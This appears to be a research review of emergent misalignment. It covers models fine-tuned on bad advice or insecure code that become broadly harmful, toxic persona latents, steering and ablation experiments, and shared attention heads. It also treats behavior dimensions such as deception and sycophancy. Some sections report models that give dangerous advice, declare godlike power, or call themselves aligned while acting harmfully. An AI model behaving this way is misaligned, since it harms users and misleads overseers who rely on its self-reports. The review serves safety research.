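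OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), suggests that the ten latents are only part of the explanation. Tom Dupré la Tour looked at the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after bad-advice training. Several of them related to answering questions or giving sensible advice. The one that fell most is especially active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of the misaligned models. But subtracting many of these latents from the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned.

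Dupré la Tour concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the helpful ones protect against it. Steering a feature can reduce misalignment even if the feature did not cause it, just as a drug can lower a fever without treating the infection. The case for the toxic persona latent is stronger because steering with it can also make an aligned model misaligned.

### The same search in four open models

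GPT-4o's weights are not public, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment on the same model, but Arditi and Chen partly reproduced the finding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ablating ten latents in a single layer of each model cut the misalignment rate considerably but not to zero.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a larger replication on those two models and on Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a misaligned and an aligned version of each model on advice about medicine, law or security, then compared the two versions to remove changes that come merely from training on medical text. Misaligned fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 16.7% to 35.0%.

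Only 7% to 27% of the latents changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Still, 7% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents is about 9,000. Vetter and colleagues took the 200 that rose most in each field and read machine-written descriptions of what activates them. Most had nothing to do with alignment. From the rest, they chose about 30 per model that seemed to involve jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes, then steered the aligned model with each one under the same 10% limit on incoherence.

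| Model | Latents steered | Latents that induced misalignment | Best rate from one latent | Best rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The most striking result came from Gemma 3, whose best latent produced misaligned answers 62.1% of the time, far more than any fine-tuning did. With 240 answers per test, sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. The latent is active on attempts to switch the model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and it resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. Results were weaker in the other models. Llama's best latent beat fine-tuning on medical advice (22.9%) but not on security advice, and Qwen's fell well short of fine-tuning.

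The effect was also more concentrated in Gemma 3, where almost all of it came from one feature and the second-best latent reached only 12.5%. Gemma 2 had three latents above 30%, and each produced a different kind of misbehavior on the same question. One led to declarations of godlike power, another to moralizing about the roles of men and women, and the third to calls for mass mobilization.

For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues compared the latents they had hand-picked by reading descriptions with 50 drawn at random from the same top-200 lists of latents that rose during fine-tuning. The random latents' best rates averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, against 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked ones. Steering with a random latent therefore had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any strong push makes a model misaligned. They report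 no such baseline for Gemma 3.

But most of the hand-picked latents also failed to induce misalignment. Only 25 of the 126 (about 20%) did, some at rates of only 4% to 9%. A sinister-sounding description is a useful clue that a latent can cause misalignment, but it is usually wrong.

The size of a latent's shift was no better as a guide. Across all four models, Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how far a latent had risen in the ranking and how strongly it steered. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in every field and reached 10.4%. The latent for grand declarations ranked between 74th and 330th, and was one of the two strongest in the model. Six of the ten latents in the GPT-4o study had ranks above 200, so a cutoff at 200 may have hidden some strong latents in the open models as well. (GPT-4o's dictionary is many times larger, so the ranks are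 not directly comparable.)

Vetter and colleagues then tried to suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and the latents ranked differently than they had at inducing it. The Gemma 3 latent that had induced misalignment 62% of the time cut it from 35.0% to 5.4% in the model trained on medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the one trained on legal advice. The weakest of Gemma 3's nine successful latents, which is active on science fiction about artificial intelligence and had induced misalignment 4.4% of the time, reduced the rates further, to 4.2% and 8.8%. In Gemma 2, the latent for moralizing about gender had induced misalignment 35% of the time but only lowered the legal model's rate from 16.7% to 14.6%.

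These failures make sense if some models became misaligned in a way that doesn't depend on the latent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the latent matches what drives the model's misalignment. They could also restore good behavior by adding latents that fine-tuning had weakened, as OpenAI had done. Adding one of these, related to the assistant's claims about its role, lowered misalignment in Llama's medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

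### Where the characters come from

If models learn the characters in pre-training, it should be possible to find the kind of text they learned them from. These models' training data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched one million web pages from a public collection for those that most activated 23 of the successful latents. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of ordinary sarcasm and mockery. The model did not necessarily learn a latent from the pages that activate it, and these pages may never have been in the training data.

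They then fine-tuned the models on the pages. For 21 of the 23 latents, training on the 1,000 most relevant pages raised the latent's activation, but the models began producing text that resembled web pages instead of coherent misaligned answers. For three of the latents, they also rewrote the pages as clean answers to plausible questions. The highest misalignment rate this produced was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. So raising a persona latent is not enough to cause coherent misalignment under every kind of training.

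Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same pages worked better. Gemma 3 gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers after training on pairs from its own latent's pages, compared with 4.0% for pairs from randomly chosen pages under the same settings, so the subject matter had some effect. Vetter and colleagues think that fine-tuning may attach an existing bad character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one, and that examples written like an assistant's answers do this efficiently. Nobody has tested whether human-written answers in the same format would work as well.

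Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to math problems, sometimes produced misaligned answers, but mostly from models that had become incoherent. The toxic persona latent was barely active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, which is plausible, but the result also means that low activity in the latent doesn't guarantee good answers.

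Moving a direction from one model to another tests for a shared origin more directly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only pre-training with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with a random direction. This supports a common origin in pre-training, but the effect is small next to the 16% to 35% that Vetter and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

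### Whether it is one character at all

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether misaligned models recognize that they are misaligned, as a person who gives harmful advice on purpose presumably would. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI system and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled.

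The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice picked the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept the worst, these three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions. When the insecure-code model had to choose between its own answer and a substitute, it chose its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

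In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behavior and the direction for describing oneself as misaligned were nearly at right angles in every model. If that holds up, at least two features are needed to describe these models, and an auditor who relied on the models' own reports would miss the one for harmful behavior. This finding fits poorly with the idea of a single malicious character, but the persona selection model doesn't require one. The character could instead do harm while believing itself good, as many fictional characters do.

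Harmful training may also damage a model's general ability to play different characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. After training on secure code the figure was 48%, and after training on insecure code it was 73%. The insecure-code versions of all four models they studied were also less consistent when the same character answered the same question again, but secure-code training alone caused most of that drop in consistency.

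They then recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B for 1,000 character descriptions. The activations varied along fewer independent dimensions in the insecure-code version than in the original or the secure-code version, most clearly in the last layers. They trained only one model of each kind, so the difference could partly come from chance variation between training runs. If it is real, strengthening a bad character is only part of what harmful fine-tuning does, and a researcher who compared two misaligned models by their toxic persona latents alone would miss the rest.

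## The view that the features depend on the training data

On the persona account, harmful training data matters mainly because it brings out a character the model already has. Other researchers think the data explains much more. In their view, a model trained on bad medical advice misbehaves most on questions that resemble its training questions, and researchers can measure this resemblance before the harmful training begins. If so, a feature found in one misaligned model may be a poor guide to a model trained on different data.

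The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment also found evidence that resemblance between prompts and training data matters. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned to continue lists of numbers. A model instructed to be evil had written the continuations, so they often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned models gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as the number lists. Similarly, asking for answers in a Python template raised the misalignment rate of every model fine-tuned on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

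Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, always in a fish dish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, turned this pattern into a measurement. They ran the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, on the questions in a harmful dataset and averaged the activations. Then they ran the same model on a new question and computed its distance from that average:

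d(x) = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where h is the activation at the last token of question x, and μ is the average over the training questions. The function cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A question with a small d looks, to the original model, much like the training data.

They took 2,000 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and kept as test questions the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil, since some requests leave no room for harm. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data. GPT-5.4 scored every answer for evilness from 0 to 100.

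The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The Spearman rank correlation averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

This is a strong result, but the correlation of −0.73 is for groups of questions. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and averaged the evilness within each group, which removes much of the scatter. If the relationship is roughly linear and the scatter is independent between questions, a correlation of about −0.23 for single questions would become −0.73 for groups of 20. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation between single questions. They also show results for the best layer of each model, although the correlation appears across many layers.

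For the three advice datasets, which make up eight of the 12 combinations, the correlation with distance may partly reflect how open the questions are. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how much freedom each question leaves the person answering, from a verbatim translation at one end to a request for advice at the other. In the advice datasets, more open questions were closer to the training data, and open questions are also easier to answer harmfully. For insecure code, openness had no strong relationship with distance.

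The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. With ordinary straight-line distance, it changed sign in Gemma 3 after insecure-code training, because straight-line distance in that model mostly reflects the length of the activation vectors.

### Why training would spread to similar questions

Distance predicts where misalignment appears but doesn't explain how it gets there. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifts activations by subtracting each question's activation before fine-tuning from its activation after. They summarized the shifts on the training questions with 128 directions, then tried to rebuild the shifts on unrelated test questions using only those directions. At the last token of the question, the rebuilt and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

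A test question's shift also followed the training shifts more closely when its original activations overlapped more with the space that the training questions occupied. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the differences between test questions, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training space accounted for only 26%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that narrow training data has too little variety for a model to learn when *not* to apply what it has learned, so the change spreads to whatever the model already represents in a similar way.

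The original model's activations, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, also predicted later misalignment. A regression on each question's activations accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores between individual questions. Distance accounted for only roughly 5%, partly because the regression uses many features and because Zhang and colleagues averaged 50 or 100 answers to each question. But the original model's activations cannot be the whole explanation, because training the same model on different harmful datasets did not produce nearly the same score on each question.

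Training and test questions can be similar in subject or in the kind of request. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on harmful examples from each of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing), then tested every model on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to another subject than to another task. A model trained to give bad tutoring in one subject was far more misaligned on tutoring questions in other subjects than a model trained on bad critiques. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model can tell the user directly what to do.

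They then repeated the experiment in an artificial world, training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on sequences of meaningless steps, with tasks such as reporting the last step. Each task had two acceptable answers, and they arbitrarily labeled one of them "misaligned". When they trained the model on the misaligned answers for one combination of task and subject, the misalignment spread to the others in the same pattern as before, more along tasks than along subjects. It also spread further from tasks that the model had learned well.

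The artificial data contains nothing evil and no characters, so explaining the pattern of spread doesn't require a persona. But Askin and colleagues say the data leaves out the meaning of harmful answers, so it can't explain why bad car advice leads a model to recommend robbing a bank.

### One misalignment direction or several

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the best-known claim that misaligned models are alike internally. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's group computed a mean-difference direction for each of several models trained on different harmful datasets. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and the group concluded that misaligned models converge on one direction.

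Li and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the choice of datasets. In the original model's activations, medical, financial and sports advice are close together, and insecure code is far from all three. The advice datasets share a format in which a user asks what to do and the model recommends something.

To test the effect of format alone, they rewrote harmful datasets in a different format while trying to keep the content. For instance, they turned an example of bad advice about blood donation into a programming task about a donor's eligibility. They also converted a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for programming advice. On average, misalignment was 52.5% lower with the code format than with the conversational one.

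A defender of the persona account could reply that the rewriting changed more than the format. A wrong rule buried in a function looks like a bug, while the same rule told to a patient looks like malice or recklessness. The code version would then be weaker evidence of a bad character. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why training on insecure code is harmless when the user asked for it. Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish an effect of the format from an effect of this weaker evidence.

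They then extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets and compared them across all layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
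| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Soligo and colleagues' finding holds for advice but not for code. The similarity between medical advice and harmless but odd opinions about music is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents malice. Rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same wrong facts, reduced its similarity to the original to 0.46, where 1 would mean identical.

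A cosine similarity of −0.04 suggests that the directions have little in common. If each direction were the sum of one shared part and an unrelated part specific to its dataset, the similarity would roughly equal the shared part's fraction of the squared length, which here is about zero. But mean differences also reflect style, and models trained on insecure code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, so part of their direction may have nothing to do with misalignment.

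Ablation is a more direct test. Li and colleagues took the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

Removing an unrelated direction should make little difference, so the threefold rise suggests that the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that was restraining the medical model, much as OpenAI's helpful-assistant latents seem to restrain GPT-4o. The evidence is thin because the test covers one model and one layer, starts from a low rate and has no random direction for comparison. Even so, the result should worry anyone who plans to use a "misalignment direction" from one model to make another safer.

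The result seems to conflict with the finding that a toxic persona latent in GPT-4o became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice. Both findings could be right if the latent accounts for only a small part of the difference between aligned and misaligned answers. Comparing mean differences would then be too crude to detect this shared feature.

### Fine-tuned models and models told to be evil

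If harmful fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil character, a fine-tuned model should behave like an ordinary one told to be evil. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing four models trained on insecure code with the same four before that training, prompted either with an evil system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) or with eight examples of evil answers before the question. This time they used all 2,000 Chatbot Arena requests, since an evil system prompt had helped select the smaller set. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

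| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average | Mean evilness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 17.5 |

Only the fine-tuned models were consistently more evil on questions close to the insecure code. Li and colleagues conclude that acquiring a general evil persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment.

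The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison supports it less firmly than the averages suggest. With an evil system prompt, Olmo showed the same trend (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while Gemma showed the opposite trend. Questions near the insecure code may therefore be easier for Olmo to answer in an evil way, whatever made it evil. The low correlation for the original models can't rule this out, because they rarely misbehave, so there is little evil behavior to correlate with anything.

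Distance from insecure code also has no obvious relevance to a model that was never shown any. A model that has just been given eight evil answers to conversational questions might well misbehave most on requests that resemble those questions. A fairer test would measure distance from the eight examples.

This evidence also refutes only a crude version of the persona account. Marks and colleagues allow the wording of a question to shift the assistant's character, so they would expect a model trained on bad code to behave worst in settings that look like code. It is hard to predict from their account how much worse the model will behave, and on which questions. The main advantage of distance is that it can be used to predict this before any harmful training takes place.

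### A direction fitted to each dataset

Li and colleagues tested versions of a question that differ in wording but not in meaning. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 different ways, and sampled 30 answers to every version. The added tokens changed the average evilness of the answers a great deal. The spread across versions of the same question averaged between 51.5 and 74.1 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data hardly predicted which versions would be worse. The mean-difference direction predicted this well in one model (a correlation of 0.69) but not in another (−0.06).

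They therefore fitted a new direction for each fine-tuned model. Let xᵢ be the original model's average activation for question i, and yᵢ the evilness score of the fine-tuned model's answer. The fitted direction v is the w that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μ)·w − yᵢ)² + α‖w‖²,

where μ is again the average over the training data, here taken over answer tokens. The first term rewards accurate predictions of evilness, and the second keeps w small so that it doesn't fit noise. To predict the evilness of a new version of a question, one subtracts μ from its activation and takes the dot product with v.

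Li and colleagues fitted v on the 822 Chatbot Arena questions and tested it on altered versions of the eight standard questions. In all three models they tested, v predicted evilness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 on questions with added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 on paraphrases. The mean-difference direction had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 on the paraphrases, and distance did worse.

So one direction can track much of a model's misalignment, which supports the hope that features are simpler than behavior in the sense of having fewer dimensions. But each fitted direction depends on a particular dataset, through both μ and the scores, so it doesn't support the hope that one feature works for every misaligned model. Fitting it also requires scores from a model that is already misaligned, whereas distance can be computed in advance. Li and colleagues did not steer with the fitted direction,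 so it is unclear whether changing it would change the misalignment.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on written examples. Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues leave open whether distance predicts anything in that setting.

### How much training, and on what

If misalignment is a form of ordinary generalization, it should depend on ordinary details of training, such as how thoroughly the model has learned its harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, the lower a model's loss on the training data, the more misaligned it was on other questions. They tried several learning rate schedules while training on risky financial advice, looking for one that would teach the model to give such advice without making it more broadly misaligned, but none did. When one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment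 score than another, their alignment scores differed by at most about 4 points out of 100 on the larger question sets.

Two model organisms may therefore differ in misalignment only because one of them fits its data more closely. Differences in fit could also explain part of the effect of format, if models learn the rewritten datasets less thoroughly. They may help explain why emergent misalignment varies across models, too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it far from universal among 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

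Small differences between datasets can also produce results that look like facts about the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it seemed to stay aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

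Askin and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tried to reverse misalignment. Aligned examples from almost any of their 12 combinations brought the rate close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. Enough good data does seem to work, even when it doesn't match the bad data. But Rao and colleagues cast doubt on whether a small number of examples is enough and how long the repair lasts. Wang and colleagues' finding that about 120 good examples were enough for GPT-4o is worth retesting with answers of equal length.

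Rao and colleagues also tested an internal signature of misalignment. Like many of the researchers in this field, they used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices instead. Edward Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that these matrices turn sharply at about the moment when a model becomes misaligned. To look for the turn, one compares the matrices at training step t with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

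cos(v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − v₍ₜ₎, v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − v₍ₜ₎).

The result is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed direction. Rao and colleagues saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later phases the measure went up and down repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the weight updates was no better as a signal.

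The experiments cover one model and mostly one dataset, and they measured weights rather than activations, so they provide little evidence about persona features. But they show that a signature from one training run can easily fail to appear in the next.

### What advice-trained models share

Haseeb and Tahir provide the best evidence that misaligned models share working parts as well as similar directions. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original's activations toward the misalignment direction. Their medical, financial and sports models had three of the top five heads in common.

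If the three sets of top five heads had been drawn at random, they would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. The actual overlap is far too large to be luck, although this figure makes it look somewhat more surprising than it is, because heads just before the layer where the effect was measured are naturally more influential, and all of the top heads come from the six layers before it.

They then ran the misaligned models with the outputs of the top five heads restored to what they would have been in the original model. The table shows misalignment rates on nine test questions, with 16 answers to each.

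| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five top heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads restored (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models without making their answers less coherent. In the medical model it removed less than half, so much of that model's misalignment must pass through other parts. As a check, Haseeb and Tahir restored the same five heads in a model trained on *good* medical advice, and its preference between aligned and misaligned answers hardly changed.

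The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir put the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another and measured how strongly the second model favored a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. The transplanted outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The medical model had written all of the fixed answers, which may have biased the results toward some transplants.

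These results come from one small model and one training run per dataset, so another run might produce a different list of heads. They are still causal evidence, unlike similarity between directions, and they fit with Nadaf's finding that the activations of three published advice-trained models had shifted in much the same way.

Haseeb and Tahir's results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found high similarity between models trained on advice. Askin and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since the three datasets share a task and differ only in subject. The two views disagree about models trained on something other than advice. The obvious next experiment is to train a fourth copy of the same model on insecure code and look for the three heads. If they turned up again, and restoring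 them made that model safer, it would be hard to maintain that the mechanism is specific to advice. If they did not turn up, the heads would be better described as the part of the model that gives bad advice.

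## How complicated the misaligned behavior itself is

Haseeb and Tahir traced much of the misalignment in two of their models to five attention heads, and Li and colleagues could predict a good deal of misalignment from one fitted direction. For results like these to show that a model is simpler inside than in its behavior, the behavior must have more dimensions when counted the same way. If a model's dangerous advice, lies and insults always increase in the same proportions, one number describes the behavior too, so a single internal direction is no simpler.

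Matoba and colleagues could compare cortical surface area with depression because they had estimated the number of genetic variants for each. Researchers who study misaligned models have mostly counted dimensions either inside the model or in its behavior, but not both.

### The participation ratio

Suppose a researcher has a table with one row for each fine-tuned model and one column for each kind of bad behavior. Principal component analysis finds the mixture of columns along which the rows differ most. It then finds the mixture, at right angles to the first, that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on until there are as many components as columns. The variation along a component is its eigenvalue, λ. The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into one number:

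PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²),

where d is the number of columns. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses it on 15 survey questions. There the ratio would approach 15 if the variation were spread evenly over 15 components, and 1 if all the answers moved together.

The ratio is easier to calculate from each component's share of the total variation, because the numerator is then 1. If eight components each hold one eighth, the squared shares add up to 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, and the ratio is 8. If one component holds 77.5% and the other seven split the rest evenly, each of the seven holds about 3.2%. The squared shares then add up to 0.6006 + 0.0072 = 0.6078, so the ratio is about 1.65. The seven small components add little to the sum because their shares are squared. With eight columns and a first component of 77.5%, the ratio must lie between 1.54 and 1.65, however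 the remaining 22.5% is divided.

### Eight behaviors in 104 fine-tuned models

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues made the most direct count of behavior with a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets and tested the resulting 104 models for eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The tests contain 3,202 items, about 400 per behavior.

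They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code got no credit for writing malware. Two judge models scored the answers. For each behavior, the shift is

Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the available room for getting worse that the fine-tuning used up. A rise from 60% to 70% therefore counts as 0.25, and a rise from 0% to 10% counts as 0.10. Harmful fine-tuning produced an average shift of 0.233. Control models, trained on harmless answers and in nearly every case on the same prompts, had an average shift of −0.023.

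To count dimensions, Domingues and colleagues first subtracted the average shifts for each model's training dataset from that model's eight shifts. They then computed the correlations between behaviors across all 104 models and took the participation ratio, which was 1.63. Shuffling the behavior labels, which removes any real relationship between the behaviors, gave 7.38 rather than 8 because unrelated columns correlate slightly by chance. Using plain differences in rates instead of Δ on the unshuffled data gave 1.67.

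For eight behaviors, the ratio equals 8 ÷ (1 + 7m), where m is the average squared correlation between two different behaviors. A ratio of 1.63 means that m is about 0.56, so the typical correlation between two behaviors, such as abusive language and made-up facts, is about 0.75. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviors increased along it. By this measure, misaligned behavior is already quite simple, and a feature inside the model can be only a little simpler.

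Effective rank, the other common way of counting, gives a somewhat larger number. It is based on the entropy of the eigenvalues and, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, is more sensitive to the small components. It is between 2.3 and 2.5 when calculated from the shares that Domingues and colleagues report.

Subtracting dataset averages limits what the count can show, because it leaves only the differences between models that had the same training. Models differ widely in how much they change at all, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, so the shared axis largely measures how susceptible a model is. Domingues and colleagues subtracted the averages to keep differences between datasets from distorting the correlations. That is reasonable, but the persona account and the training-data account disagree about those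 differences. The count could be 1.63 even if insecure code and bad medical advice produced quite different mixtures of bad behavior.

### Models with the same misalignment rate

A single misalignment rate also leaves out much of the variation in how the same 104 models behave. Domingues and colleagues asked each model the eight standard questions from the insecure-code experiment and compared the resulting rate with the model's profile of eight behaviors. The rate tracked the overall size of the change well (rank correlation 0.84), but it left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. The longer set of 56 questions still left 35.8% unexplained.

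The 104 models form 5,356 pairs. In 1,317 of these, about a quarter, the two models have identical rates, probably because many models scored zero on the standard questions. Of the pairs with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, four times what resampling the test items for one model would produce. When a pair differed by more than 0.20, the largest gap was in deception 63% of the time and in discrimination 21%.

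A score of zero can miss real changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and training on wrong math answers gave a rate of 0.00 but a shift of 0.31 in deception.

The behavior has fewer than two dimensions, yet the standard rate misses two fifths of the variation in it, partly because that rate is not the best possible single number. The first component is the best single-number summary of the eight behaviors, and even it leaves out 22.5% of the variation. The standard rate comes from a handful of unrelated questions, and the profiles it is used to explain apparently include the differences between datasets that were removed for the dimension count.

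A small component can also matter a great deal for one behavior. The second component holds only 9.8% of the total variation, but it consists mostly of deception, which has a loading of 0.86. Each behavior contributes one eighth of the total, so the component's share equals about 78% of one behavior's variation. About 74% of that share (0.86²) belongs to deception, so the component accounts for roughly 58% of the variation in deception while adding almost nothing to the participation ratio. One number is therefore enough to judge whether a model has become generally worse, but not whether it lies.

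Some of this extra dimension may be measurement error. Deception and weapons help correlated least with the overall shift, and the judges also agreed least with human labels on these two behaviors. Kappa was 0.44 and 0.36 for the two judges on deception and 0.30 for both on weapons help, compared with averages of about 0.6 over all eight behaviors. These figures are rough because they rest on about 22 answers per behavior. Poor measurement weakens a behavior's correlation with the others, so better judges might bring the dimension count even closer to one.

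But harmful training raised the deception scores by 0.43 on average, while the harmless controls lowered them by 0.11, so the scores are not just noise. The number of dimensions is less certain because Domingues and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, and an odd profile may also come from one unlucky training run.

### Refusing, telling the truth and flattering

Studies of other collections of models find different numbers of dimensions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined which harmful requests models answer and found essentially one dimension, with a dominance ratio of 7.37 between the eigenvalues. A model that answers more harmful requests of one kind tends to answer more of the other kinds.

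One dimension is no longer enough to explain the results when the tests also cover truthfulness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation, while the best fit used three factors and explained 77%. How strictly a model refuses was almost uncorrelated with how truthful it is (0.01). This is broadly consistent with EMERGE, where deception stood apart from the main group, although hallucination, which also concerns the truth, moved with that group.

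Such counts can also depend on a few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which covers tests of AI agents, the first component accounted for 48.7% of the variation, but one behavior's relationship to that component changed sign when the researchers left out Meta's models. A standard test for how many components exceed chance then kept none, and the researchers declined to infer any general safety factor.

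The difference probably arises because released models reflect their developers' many separate choices about what to refuse and how to handle facts, while the EMERGE models differ mainly in how strongly one kind of harmful fine-tuning affected them. That fine-tuning pushes most bad behaviors up together, so the low count may be specific to this way of making a model misaligned. This matters for model organisms because a model that became misaligned by accident during ordinary training might not have such a simple profile.

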